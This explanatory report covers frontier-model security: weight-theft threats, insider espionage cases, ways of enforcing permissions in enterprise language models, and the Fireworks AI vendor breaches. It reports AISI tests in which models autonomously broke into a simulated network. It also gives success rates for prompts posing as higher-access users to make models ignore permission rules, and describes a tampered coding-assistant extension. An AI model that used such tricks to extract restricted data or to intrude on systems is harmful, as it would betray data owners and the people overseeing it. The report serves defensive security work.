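RAND's grades are based on the assumption that skilled attackers are scarce and expensive. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, weakens this assumption. It reports that these two OpenAI models compromised the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model that took part in the Hugging Face intrusion, never succeeded.

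The institute had hardened the network and left no deliberate way in, and both models did original security research to get through. However, OpenAI's safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. The test therefore does not show that the models could have stolen weights from a developer with a working security team.

Still, 168 dollars is well within the budget of the amateur attacker RAND describes. The price of a break-in is no longer a good guide to how sophisticated the method is, so a developer that aims for SL2 because it expects only modest attackers may be judging them by out-of-date costs. Most amateurs cannot get such a model without its safeguards, but somebody who stole its weights could remove the safeguards and then use the model to attack another developer.

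The test also suggests spending more on detection and limits on outgoing data if hardening alone will not keep such a model out, because these defenses still work after a break-in. Defenders can use the same tools. At 168 dollars a run, a developer could attack a copy of its own network every night for about 61,000 dollars a year.

### What developers have promised

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a policy that ties security to what a model can do. The policies differ most in how clearly each company names the attackers it expects to stop.

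Anthropic was the most specific about its protections. In May 2025 it applied a stricter standard, ASL-3, to its Claude Opus 4 model. The standard's more than 100 controls included two-person approval for access to weights and early limits on outgoing data. It covers theft by criminal groups, corporate spies and most insiders. It excludes states that target the company specifically and sophisticated insiders who have or can obtain access to the systems that process the weights. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the underlying policy to separate what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

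Google DeepMind uses RAND's levels directly. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommends SL2 for models that could give substantial help with mass-casualty attacks, SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. Nevo criticises the SL2 recommendation because that level is not meant to stop crime syndicates or insiders. DeepMind argues that strict security at one company protects society only if others with similar models do the same. This is true of dangerous capabilities that several models share, but every company could use the same argument to justify waiting.

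OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 requires stronger security for models with "High" capability. Nevo complains that it contains no commitment to concrete measures or benchmarks. This is a little harsh, since an appendix covers areas such as access management and layered defences, but it does not name an attacker that these should withstand. In the framework, OpenAI also promised to halt development of models with "Critical" capability until it had specified adequate safeguards and security. It has since rated GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, so the practical requirements of that standard matter much more now than they did in 2025.

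The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but all three companies have signed it. Signatories with the most capable models must define which attackers they aim to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. This minimum is close to RAND's SL3. The recommended measures include a register of every place that stores the weights, encryption, direct access for only a few people, background checks and independent testing. A company may use other measures if they achieve the same aims.

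### Two insider cases

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded over 2,000 pages of confidential files to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. According to VOA Chinese's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026), he negotiated to become chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founded another while still working at Google. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned.

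A jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. On 20 August the judge threw out part of the verdict, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge acquitted Ding of espionage, for lack of proof that Ding had intended to work with the Chinese government, but upheld the theft conviction. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the US State Department sanctioned his company and investors connected with it.

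The judge described Ding's theft from Google as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", yet it went on for almost a year. Spread evenly over that time, 2,000 pages come to about six a day, too few to trigger an alarm based on volume. Google could have blocked uploads from work computers to personal accounts, but it is a cloud provider, and many of its employees upload files to cloud accounts as part of their jobs. An alarm based on which files Ding opened, and whether his current project needed them, might have worked better.

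The second case is still before the courts. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) sets out the allegations against Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer who joined OpenAI in July 2025. On about 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recorder wrapped in toilet paper in a USB port behind a television in an executive conference room. OpenAI concluded that it had been installed about two days earlier. Cameras had filmed Alfozan near the room, where he was not authorized to attend meetings, on several dates. The FBI arrested him on 9 October, and prosecutors charged him with intercepting or trying to intercept conversations, but have not charged him with stealing weights.

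The extent of foreign government involvement is in dispute. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* reports that prosecutors accused the Saudi government of booking flights for Alfozan and his family to leave the country, and that the Saudi consulate offered to pay his entire bond. Magistrate Judge Alex Tse still released him on 24 November on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor, and said, "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now." KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reports that prosecutors planned to ask a judge on 3 December to return him to custody.

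*OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) cites researchers who want tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information. If the allegations are true, controls on files would not have helped, because the information was in a conversation. OpenAI had already excluded Alfozan from the meetings, but it would have had to enforce that rule physically, for example with a lock that opens only for authorised staff, a television without working ports and regular searches for hidden devices. Its staff found the recorder within days, which supports the case for searches.

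### Knowledge in people and documents

Both cases concern know-how, and RAND extended its framework to such knowledge in 2026. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) defines an algorithmic insight as a technique or piece of design knowledge that materially improves an AI system. It reports that from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power language models needed to reach a given performance about every eight months. A rival 16 months behind on algorithms would therefore have needed about four times as much computing power for the same result, and a stolen insight could close part of that gap.

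Insights are harder to protect than weights because they are small and widespread. The same idea may exist in code, a design document, a chat message and the memories of 30 engineers. Thiergart observes that some secrets take up only a few lines of code. Limits on outgoing data won't stop an employee from remembering them, and employees can legally change jobs.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 attack vectors and define five security levels for protecting insights. The experts they consulted considered recruitment, careless conversation and other human routes highly feasible for every grade of attacker, including amateurs. The main defence is compartmentalisation, dividing knowledge so that few people know all of it. The first two security levels are mostly ordinary good practice. The third adds formal document classification, an insider-threat programme and separate network zones.

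The top two levels would change how researchers live and work, and might require shielded rooms, government-style vetting, and restrictions on travel and communication. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect protecting insights to conflict with productivity more than protecting weights does, because restrictions on shared knowledge affect everyone's daily work. They accept that a developer might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights. This seems sensible for most developers, since an interface in front of the weights interrupts researchers much less than a ban on discussing their work with the next team.

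### Whether state-proof security is worth the cost

The first revision of a standard for SL5 appeared in 2026. One of its building blocks is the weight enclave, an isolated part of the data centre that holds the weights. The standard concentrates on measures with long lead times, such as building facilities, buying hardware and training an organisation to run them. According to the standard, developers must start on these now if they want the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Some of the requirements approximate what governments do for themselves, and developers may eventually need a government's help to meet them.

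There are good reasons to doubt that a developer could ever fully reach SL5. An attacker may spend years and a billion dollars and needs to succeed only once, while the developer has to use the weights every day. RAND's list of attack vectors cannot include methods that intelligence agencies have kept secret from everyone RAND interviewed. Companies may also find full isolation too inconvenient, adopt something weaker and call it by the same name.

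Thiergart takes the goal seriously but identifies several obstacles. Leading laboratories employ many foreign researchers whom they cannot replace, and US security clearances take too long for the industry. She thinks the extreme compartmentalisation of secret government programmes would reduce productivity too much, and few engineers would move to a data centre in the desert. She also lists as an open question whether a developer could still run its models for users at SL5.

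Nevo recommends developing the tools first and deciding later whether to use them. He proposes starting with small government-backed facilities that run models without training them, then building full-size secure data centres, which would cost tens of billions of dollars. He argues that companies will not pay for this themselves, because the public would bear much of the harm from a theft and a company that spends more on security than its rivals falls behind them.

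The cost in research speed depends on numbers that nobody has measured, but an invented example shows which ones matter. Suppose a developer is six months ahead of its rivals and would lose that lead in a theft. If strict security reduces the yearly chance of theft from 40% to 10%, it saves on average

$$0.3 \times 6 = 1.8 \text{ months of lead a year}$$

The security measures are worth having if they slow research by 10%, a loss of 1.2 months a year, but not if they slow it by 20%, a loss of 2.4 months. The example leaves out harm to the public, which is a reason for stricter security when the model could help with mass-casualty attacks. It also assumes that the measures work. If they reduce the chance of theft only to 30%, they save 0.6 months, which is less than the time lost to even a 10% slowdown.

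Thiergart also argues that even if China caught up, both sides would have reasons to sabotage each other's models. Isolation and tight control over who can change the weights protect against sabotage as well as theft, so these measures would keep some value even after the secrets were no longer worth stealing.

The case is strongest for measures that hardly slow research, such as keeping fewer copies of the weights, hardening interfaces and limiting outgoing data. These would also have to be in place before SL5 could work. Measures that take a long time to build come next, because a developer that is already building a data centre can include shielding and room for an isolated network far more cheaply than it could rebuild later. Restrictions on travel and conversation can wait until a model is dangerous enough to justify them, provided that somebody has written down that threshold in advance.

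## Enforcing permissions on what a model can reveal

A model can reveal confidential data even if nobody steals its weights. Suppose the payroll company builds a second assistant, for its own 200 staff, and fine-tunes it on everything in the company's document store. A support worker asks it what the finance director earns. She doesn't have permission to open the salary spreadsheet in the document store, but the model's weights don't include those permissions, so the assistant may tell her. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025) warns that fine-tuning on internal data can leak it to unauthorised users, and that retrieval increases the risk.

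The company can enforce permissions in several ways. It can separate the data before training, so that each part of the model learns from only one department's documents. It can keep confidential documents out of training and fetch them when someone asks a question, after checking that person's permissions. It can also give the model everything and rely on it to refuse to reveal what a user isn't allowed to see, which is the easiest option to set up but the least trustworthy.

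### One adapter per permission group

The company could train a separate model for each department, but that is expensive, and each model would learn from only a small share of the documents. A cheaper method is to share one base model and give each department an adapter, a small set of extra weights. The most common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves a table of weights $W$ unchanged and adds the product of two thin tables:

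$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a LoRA rank of 16, $B$ and $A$ together contain 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% as many. The company can therefore store dozens of adapters and switch between them for each question.

In *Permissioned LLMs*, Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025) train one adapter for each security domain, a set of records that require identical credentials. When a user asks a question, the surrounding system identifies her, looks up her domains and switches on only the matching adapters. The user cannot change this selection. If a support worker lacks access to personnel records, the personnel adapter plays no part in calculating her answer, so no wording of the question can extract the director's salary from it. This guarantee holds only if someone put the salary spreadsheet in the right domain and the base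 model was never trained on it.

Many employees need access to more than one domain, and adapters trained separately do not combine well. Jayaraman and colleagues tried three schemes, which the table applies to a company with ten domains.

| Scheme | Answer for a user with several domains | Adapters to train | Work when a document changes domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activate | Average the effects of her adapters | 10 | Retrain 2 |
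| Merge | Combine her adapters into one in advance | 10 | Retrain 2 and repeat the merges that use them |
| Union | Train an adapter on all her domains together | Up to 1,023 | Retrain up to 512 |

With Activate, performance collapsed when a user had more than two domains. With Merge, it declined less sharply as the number of domains rose. Union gave the best answers but needed by far the most training, since $n$ domains have $2^n - 1$ possible combinations. A company with 200 staff needs at most 200 of these, and probably about 20.

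*AdapterSwap* (Fleshman, Khan and colleagues, 2024) adds a step that chooses adapters by topic. A small model ranks the adapters by how well they fit the question, and the system excludes any that the user isn't allowed to use. The researchers treated each of 21 websites as a permission group, gave the model the first half of a page and measured its perplexity in predicting the rest. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words left to choose from at each step, so 1 would be perfect. Across four base models, perplexity was between 1.9 and 4.2 with access to all the adapters, and between 15.2 and 68.0 without the one trained on that website.

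This is good evidence that the adapters hold the knowledge. The results are less encouraging for users with broad access, since the topic ranking put the right adapter first only 69% to 81% of the time. Averaging the top two adapters to be safe gave worse results, and for three of the four base models, perplexity was then higher than when the right adapter was unavailable. *AC-LoRA* (Lazier, 2025) also selects adapters by similarity and permission, but merges the responses according to their similarity scores. It reports results that match or exceed those of leading ways of mixing adapters.

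Nobody has fully explained why adapters interfere with one another. Their changes to the weights may point in overlapping directions. In *PermDoRA*, Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues (2026) tested this idea with a merging method designed to preserve each adapter's direction, and found no consistent advantage over plain averaging. They suspect that the interference arises later, when the combined changes pass through the rest of the network. But their merged adapters answered only about 0.5% to 1.2% of the questions in one factual test correctly, so that test could hardly have shown a difference between the methods.

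The results of an access-control test are easy to misread. Jayaraman and colleagues propose an audit in which the auditor asks the same questions under different users' permissions and compares the answers. One of their scores measures how well an auditor can tell a domain's training records from those of other domains when only that domain's adapter is on. They count a high score as good because it means the adapter knows its own domain and not the others. Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues measured about 0.61 for merged adapters, where 0.5 is chance, and treat a score above chance as a sign of weak privacy. Both interpretations make sense, because a high score shows that the domains are separate and also that an authorised user might find out whether a particular record was in the training data.

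Another approach is to build the separation into the original training. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), the model has a small module for each sensitive subject, and training on text about that subject mostly changes that module. Deleting the module removes most of the model's knowledge of the subject. The method was meant to restrict dangerous subjects such as virology, but it could also keep different departments' data separate.

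The researchers scored each model by how far through training an ordinary model was when it performed equally well. With the modules removed, their 800-million-weight model scored 54% on the missing subjects, while models that had never seen the sensitive data scored 53%. Switching on all four modules at once lowered the virology score only from 99% to 95%, whereas adding four LoRA adapters together lowered it from 95% to 78%.

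Few document stores are completely labelled, so the results with missing labels are the most relevant to companies. When half the training data had no labels, deleting the modules left the model at 60% on the removed subjects, while a model trained on filtered data stayed at 85% because the filter had missed unlabelled sensitive text. The largest model in the study had five billion weights, and Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, has not used the method in production. The tests measured knowledge of whole subjects, so they do not show whether the method would hide a single fact, such as one person's salary.

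Adapters handle changes to users' permissions easily. If the support worker moves to the personnel department, an administrator edits one line and her next question uses the personnel adapter. Changes to documents are harder, because the old adapter has to lose what it learned. Fleshman and colleagues retrain only the adapter that saw the document, which takes far less work than retraining the whole model but still requires training. *Memory Adapters Enable Fast, Flexible Knowledge Unlearning in LLMs*, by Grimes, Kuo and colleagues, describes storing what the model learns from each document in small separate sets of weights, so that the system can include or exclude individual documents for each question. That would suit shifting permissions much better if it works outside the benchmark they tested it on.

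For now, adapters suit an organisation with a few large domains that rarely change. They would be a poor choice for the company's customer-facing assistant, which would need 3,000 adapters, one per customer. Most customers would have too few tickets to train a useful one.

### Checking permissions at retrieval

With retrieval-augmented generation, confidential documents can stay out of the model's weights. *SoK* (Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026), a review of 72 papers on privacy in such systems, divides the process into indexing, retrieval and generation. During indexing, software cuts each document into passages, and an embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. During retrieval, the system turns the question into a vector and looks for the passages with the closest vectors. It then adds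 their text to the prompt, and the model writes an answer.

In a simplified example where each vector has only two numbers, a question about sick pay is at (0.9, 0.1), a passage on sick leave at (0.8, 0.2) and one on parking at (0.1, 0.9). The distances from the question are 0.14 and 1.13, so the system retrieves the passage on sick leave. Comparing the question with a million passages one by one would be slow. A vector index therefore links each passage to its near neighbours, and the search moves from neighbour to neighbour towards the question. This is fast but sometimes misses a close passage.

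The index knows nothing about permissions, so the system has to add them. The simplest way is to search the whole index and discard the results that the user may not read. This works well for a manager who may read most of the store, but badly for a contractor who may read very little. If a user may read a share $p$ of the documents, spread evenly through the index, the search needs about

$$n = \frac{k}{p}$$

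candidates to find $k$ permitted ones. To find ten when the user may read 1%, it needs about 1,000. Even then the chance of getting ten or more is only 54%, and raising it to 95% takes about 1,570. The even spread is the weak assumption. Personnel staff mostly ask about personnel matters, where the nearest passages are ones they may read, so they need fewer candidates. Someone asking about another department's work needs more.

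Real searches do more work than this because an approximate index examines several times as many candidates as it returns. In *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*, Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026) multiply the size of the whole candidate list by an inflation factor, which is the number of passages in the index divided by the number the user may read. If the user may read 1% of the passages, the factor is 100, so a search that normally keeps 50 candidates has to keep 5,000. If the system keeps fewer to save time, the user gets an incomplete answer without knowing it. They point out that in a hospital, missing a permitted record could change a treatment decision.

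The opposite solution is a separate index for each role, containing only what that role may read. Searches are fast and need no filter, but a passage that eight roles may read is stored eight times. In the experiments of Zhong and colleagues, one index per role took 27 times the storage of a single shared index. An index for each user or each combination of roles increased storage more than 50-fold and made searches less than twice as fast.

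Their own system, HoneyBee, is a compromise that divides the documents into partitions that may overlap, copying a passage into a second partition only when the time saved justifies the space. An administrator sets a storage limit and the share of relevant results that searches must find, and an algorithm looks for a good division within those limits. For each search, HoneyBee uses a routing table to choose which partitions to visit, then filters out any forbidden passages. At its best, it ran six times faster than a single shared index filtered with row-level security, a database feature that checks permissions row by row. It needed 1.4 times the storage.

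A million passages with 768 numbers each need about 3.1 gigabytes. At these ratios, HoneyBee would need 4.3 gigabytes, and separate indexes for each role would need 83 gigabytes in total. The payroll company could store either, but the difference would matter to a company with a billion passages. The ratios depend on how much the roles overlap.

Han and colleagues argue that HoneyBee's partitions are too coarse, because all of a role's data has to fit inside one. They first group passages that exactly the same roles may read. Suppose 40,000 passages are open only to personnel staff, and another 10,000 to both personnel and finance. Merging the two groups into one index takes no extra space, but finance staff then search 50,000 passages to find the 10,000 they may read, an inflation factor of five. Keeping the shared group in its own index and copying it into the personnel index takes 10,000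 extra entries, but neither role then searches passages it may not read. Their algorithm makes the copies that save the most search time for the space they take, and merges groups when the storage budget runs out.

Han and colleagues' two variants ran 8 to 43 times faster than HoneyBee on three datasets. However, they chose the test conditions and assumed that every search came from someone with a single role, while most staff at the payroll company have two. They also confirm that a single index with a filter is more efficient when a user may read a large part of the collection, so a company with mostly open documents has little reason to adopt either system.

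These papers are mainly about speed, which does not guarantee security. Each additional copy of a passage must also be updated when its permissions change. If an index contains only permitted passages, there may be no filter after the routing table, so one wrong entry in the table can expose the whole index. A company of this size would probably do best with one index and a wide search. Whichever layout it chooses, it should check each selected passage against the user's permissions a final time before adding the text to the prompt, which takes one lookup per passage.

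The order matters because the model can repeat anything in its prompt. Some systems retrieve everything relevant and instruct the model not to reveal certain parts, so enforcement depends on the model following that instruction.

### Teaching the model to refuse

*Role-Conditioned Refusals*, by Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025), tests how well models enforce permissions themselves. It uses two public collections, Spider and BIRD, in which a model has to turn an English question into a database query. The researchers created four roles for each database. One could read everything, another only some tables, another only selected columns of every table, and the last only a few harmless tables and summary figures. The resulting test set had about 19,600 cases from 153 Spider databases and about 35,800 from 80 BIRD databases. In each case, the model was given the role's permissions and had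 to write the query or refuse.

The main score, F1, combines two measures. Precision $P$ is the share of refusals that were justified, and recall $R$ is the share of forbidden requests that the model refused:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

A model that refuses everything has perfect recall but poor precision, which lowers its F1 score. In the first setup, one model made the whole decision. In the second, one model wrote the query and another checked it against the permissions. The table shows the results for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini with no worked examples in the prompt.

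| Test | Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Forbidden requests allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | One step | 0.912 | 0.708 | 0.797 | 29% |
| Spider | Separate check | 0.893 | 0.862 | 0.877 | 14% |
| BIRD | One step | 0.649 | 0.762 | 0.701 | 24% |
| BIRD | Separate check | 0.775 | 0.947 | 0.852 | 5% |

The separate check clearly helped, but F1 makes the results look better than they are for security. F1 gives equal weight to unnecessary refusals and leaks, whereas a defender cares much more about leaks, shown in the last column. The comparison also depends on the prompt. With a few worked examples, the one-step method reached 0.832 on Spider and 0.780 on BIRD, closing much of the gap, while adding examples to the two-step method made it worse.

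Klisura and colleagues also fine-tuned two small models to respect permissions. The better one, a version of Mistral-7B, scored 0.933 on new Spider cases but only 0.663 on BIRD, which it had not trained on. All the methods did worse as the permission rules got longer. On BIRD, the two-step method's score fell from 0.90 with short rules to 0.69 with long ones. Real companies have long rules that are often incomplete or contradictory, and the test did not include rules with those flaws.

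These numbers are now mostly of historical interest, because GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, the other models in the study were small or are also old, and a leading model of late 2026 would very probably make fewer mistakes. A more lasting problem is that the check doesn't need a language model. The researchers found the correct answers with an ordinary program that compared the tables and columns in each query with the role's permissions. A database can do the same when it runs a query under the user's own account, without letting 5% of forbidden requests through. For database queries, a model's refusal is therefore useful mainly for explaining why the query would fail.

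Permissions are harder to enforce on free text, because no program can list the facts a paragraph draws on. Some researchers therefore try to make the model's behaviour depend on the user's identity. In *sudoLLM*, Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues add a subtle signal to authorised users' questions and train the model to give sensitive information only when the signal is present.

### Steering the model's internal state

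Two methods from 2026 work on the model's activations, the numbers each layer calculates as it processes text. When researchers give a model the same question with different permission rules, the activations in its middle layers form separate clusters. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes one of them, which uses the average activations for each department as an anchor. For each new question, the system measures how far the activations are from the anchor for the user's department. If they are close, the model answers normally, and if they are very far, the system refuses. In between, it pushes the activations towards that anchor and away from those of other departments.

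The researchers tested this on 11,000 questions about five departments, with three models of seven or eight billion weights. The violation rate was 1.8% to 3.3% with the rules in the prompt and 0.5% to 0.9% with the new method. The score counts words restricted to a department, so it could miss a secret that the model paraphrased. The researchers also tried prompts written as if they came from someone with more access. These succeeded 28% to 31% of the time against the rules in the prompt and 8% to 10% of the time against the new method. The new method made answers 10% to 25% slower.

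Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PERMIT*, a paper that shares several authors with the previous one, found that permissions affect activations in surprisingly few ways. In one model with 3,584 numbers per layer, 13 directions accounted for 80% of the variation. PERMIT learns a small set of such directions $R$ and adjusts the activations $h$ only along them:

$$h' = h + \alpha R^{\top}\left(\psi_k(Rh) - Rh\right)$$

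Here $\psi_k$ is a learned adjustment for permission level $k$, and $\alpha$ sets its strength. A weak adjustment left noticeable leaks, and a strong one also suppressed permitted information. The best value of $\alpha$ was around 0.5.

The test used simulated hospital records with four roles and four permission levels per role. Both models received the full record, including the parts the user was not allowed to see. Without rules, they leaked restricted information in about 97% of cases. Rules in the prompt cut this to 9% for the first model and 42% for the second, while the better version of PERMIT cut it to 0% and 2.5%. When the prompts also included attempts to trick the first model into ignoring the rules, it leaked 1% of the time with PERMIT and 14% with rules in the prompt.

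A 1% leak rate would be excellent for an accidental fault, but attackers can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of causing at least one leak. At the 9.3% rate that Zhang and colleagues measured for one model, ten attempts give a 62% chance. Repeated attempts with the same failed trick are not really independent, but an attacker who adapts to each refusal may do better than these figures suggest.

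Both methods also need a trustworthy system outside the model to establish who the user is and what she may see. Sun and colleagues do not claim formal security guarantees for PERMIT. They describe it as a way to strengthen existing access control, not replace it, which seems right. PERMIT might be most useful where a document mixes permitted and forbidden facts so closely that nobody can separate them beforehand. The evidence so far comes from small models, and neither paper tested a leading one.

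### What an outside check still misses

An ordinary access check compares the user's identity with a list, so it gives the same result however the request is worded. An auditor can test it for every role, and a programmer can trace a mistake to the faulty line. None of this is true of a model's refusals, even when they are nearly always correct. Keeping forbidden text away from the model is therefore the firmer boundary, with refusals or steering as a second layer. Permission-separated adapters provide the same kind of boundary as retrieval checks, because ordinary code decides which adapters to switch on.

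The check can't protect a document whose permissions are too broad. Suppose someone shared a folder of salary reviews with the whole company in 2021 and forgot about it, and for years nobody came across it because nobody knew where to look. Once the assistant indexes the folder, it can find the right page when the support worker asks about the finance director, and every check passes because the worker has permission to read it. Before connecting a document store, the company could log in as its least privileged employee and search for words such as "salary", "dismissal" and "password". It could also leave out whole folders that the assistant doesn't need.

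The index's copy of permissions can also be out of date. If the index copies permissions every midnight and an employee leaves the personnel department at nine in the morning, she can keep retrieving personnel files for 15 hours. The final check before the prompt prevents this only if it reads permissions from the document store rather than the index. Passages and vectors from deleted documents also stay in the index until something removes them. Similarly, an answer the employee received last week stays in her chat history after she loses access to its source, and the assistant may read that history when it answers her next question.

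Inference is the hardest problem, because the user is allowed to read every document involved. Besides combining pay totals with headcounts, an assistant can compare totals over time. If a customer's payroll was 84,000 dollars in May and 79,500 in June, and a staff notice says that one person left at the end of May, that person probably earned 4,500 a month. People could always work this out by hand, but an assistant can compare hundreds of documents to answer a casual question, and the user may not realise that she has asked for something confidential.

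Differential privacy, which adds random noise to published figures, limits such inferences, but payroll staff need exact totals. The company could hide totals for very small groups, restrict how many customers' records the model can use to answer one question, or have a second model check the answers for personal details. The second model will sometimes be wrong, but here it would not replace a check that ordinary code could do better.

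## How data was exposed through AI vendors

The payroll company can check permissions only on the copies of data in its own systems. When it sends tickets to the labelling firm or the grading model's owner, anyone with that vendor's credentials may be able to read them. The company may learn of a theft only when the vendor reports it.

Intruders broke into the infrastructure company Fireworks AI twice in October 2026. Three of its customers have since published notices about data they lost: Uber, Notion (workplace software) and Cursor (an AI coding tool). The breaches affected them differently because each had given Fireworks a different kind of access.

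### Two intrusions at Fireworks

Fireworks runs and trains open-weight models for more than 10,000 customers. On 6 October it found that someone was misusing its internal credentials. The intruder had reached the environment variables (settings that a program reads when it starts) of some customers' evaluation jobs. Customers had stored keys and tokens in these variables so that the jobs could log in to other services.

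Fireworks published its first notice on 9 October. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), which compares the statements of all four companies, reports that Fireworks then had no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets or traffic. A month later, outside investigators had found that the intruders also reached account and billing information and, for a limited set of customers, secrets, datasets and incomplete model weights.

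Part of this damage came from the other intrusion, which began at a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines. The provider had a security incident on 23 October. The next day an intruder used the provider to reach Fireworks' development machines and ran an unauthorised program there, which exposed more customer data. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the November notice, reports that Fireworks detected this intrusion the same day. Fireworks has seen no successful intrusion into its customer-facing systems since 25 October.

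Fireworks has not explained how the intruders first obtained its internal credentials. It blames a criminal group that steals access to language models and resells it, a practice known as LLMjacking. The attribution is Fireworks' own, but it would explain why the intruders targeted stored keys. Greig cites researchers at Google and its subsidiary Mandiant, who have seen LLMjacking cause more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day. Some victims lost $1 million before they cut off the thieves' access.

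Three days passed between Fireworks' discovery and its first notice. At $100,000 a day, the owner of one stolen key could have lost $300,000 in that time. A spending limit of $500 a day on that key would have reduced the loss to $1,500. Such a limit is one of the few defences that customers can set up themselves and that keep working while the vendor investigates.

Fireworks has since replaced the affected credentials and service accounts and withdrawn excess permissions. It also moved some training jobs to a more isolated environment and, for some services, temporarily stopped customers from uploading and downloading datasets themselves.

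### Uber: valid credentials and silent alerts

Uber had put images of driver's licences in a cloud storage environment it built for Fireworks to work in. Lilly (2026), in *Hackers Take Uber Data For A Ride, Stealing Nearly 150,000 Driver Licenses*, cites an Iowa filing that dates the theft to 7 October. If that date is right, the intruder read Uber's data a day after Fireworks had found the misuse and begun to contain it, so Fireworks had evidently not yet disabled every credential the intruder held.

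Fireworks told Uber about the breach on 9 October, and Uber cut its data connections with the company. Claims Journal's *Uber Says US Drivers' License Data Stolen in Data Breach* (2026), a Reuters story, adds that by 13 October Uber's investigation had confirmed the loss of personal information. Uber's letters to drivers are dated 10 November.

Uber's filing in Oregon gives the total number of people affected as 149,346. The first press reports could not give a total, and Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (2026) counted about 7,870 people from notices in three states. The thieves took names, home addresses, dates of birth and licence numbers along with the images. As of its November letter, Uber had not identified any misuse of the data.

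Uber had set up alerts for unauthorised access to this environment, but according to the TechCrunch report in Slashdot's *Uber Says Hackers Stole Info On Nearly 150K Driver's Licenses* (2026), "no alerts were triggered" because the intruders used Fireworks' own credentials. An alert that checks only for unknown identities will miss an intruder using the vendor's credentials. Alerts also need to check behaviour, such as where requests come from, how much data they read and when they are made.

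A daily limit on reads would have helped even without an alert. If the vendor's credentials had allowed 5,000 images a day, and there was one image per driver, copying all 149,346 would have taken about 30 days. The thief would have had roughly 10,000 when Uber cut the connection two days later. Whether such a limit would have been practical depends on what the vendor used the images for. A job that reads each new licence once needs only a small daily allowance, but training a model means reading the whole collection, often several times, which looks much like a theft. For training, Uber could have opened the store only during the run.

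Uber gave the vendor a separate data store, which limited the loss to the data Uber had put there. CyberSec24's *Uber Breach Exposes 149,346 Driver’s License Records* (2026) reports Uber's statement that the stolen credentials did not give access to any of its other systems.

### Cursor: from a read-only key to a tampered extension

Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* describes how an intruder obtained a key from Fireworks and copied data from a store that Cursor kept for Fireworks. Cursor had issued Fireworks the key, which gave read-only access to the store. The store held traces, step-by-step records of what a coding agent read, wrote and ran. Most dated from 2025, and all came from users whose settings let Cursor train models on their sessions.

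Coding agents routinely handle passwords and keys, and a small number of the traces contained credentials that nobody had removed. Fewer than 0.01% of Cursor's customers had such credentials exposed. However, an intruder needs only one working key and can search a large collection within minutes for text that looks like one. A filter that removes 99% of the secrets from a store of 1,000 would still leave ten for an intruder to find.

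The intruder used these credentials to get into several online services that Cursor uses, presumably because the traces included sessions by Cursor's own staff. Those services held old source code, customer-support emails, summaries of some agents' conversations, and more credentials, including some that users had sent to the support team.

On 29 October the intruder used a credential stolen from Cursor's internal systems to plant a tampered copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, in Cursor's marketplace for editor extensions. It was there for about 11 hours, from about 2:27 am to 1:35 pm Pacific time (Rojas, 2026, *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*). The extension tried to install a backdoor that would give the intruder remote login to the developer's computer, and Cursor warns that uninstalling the extension may not be enough. At most 5,000 users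 requested the affected versions that day.

The intruder only had to replace the temporary copy of the file that Cursor's servers cache and send to users. This did not require breaking into Anthropic or Open VSX, the public registry where the marketplace gets its extensions. As with the swapped weight file, comparing each extension with a signed hash before installing it would have exposed the change.

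The read-only permission stopped the intruder from planting poisoned examples in the traces. It could not protect the rest of Cursor, because the text the intruder read included login credentials for other systems. To judge how much harm a vendor's key could do, a company therefore has to examine the stored text as well as the permissions on it.

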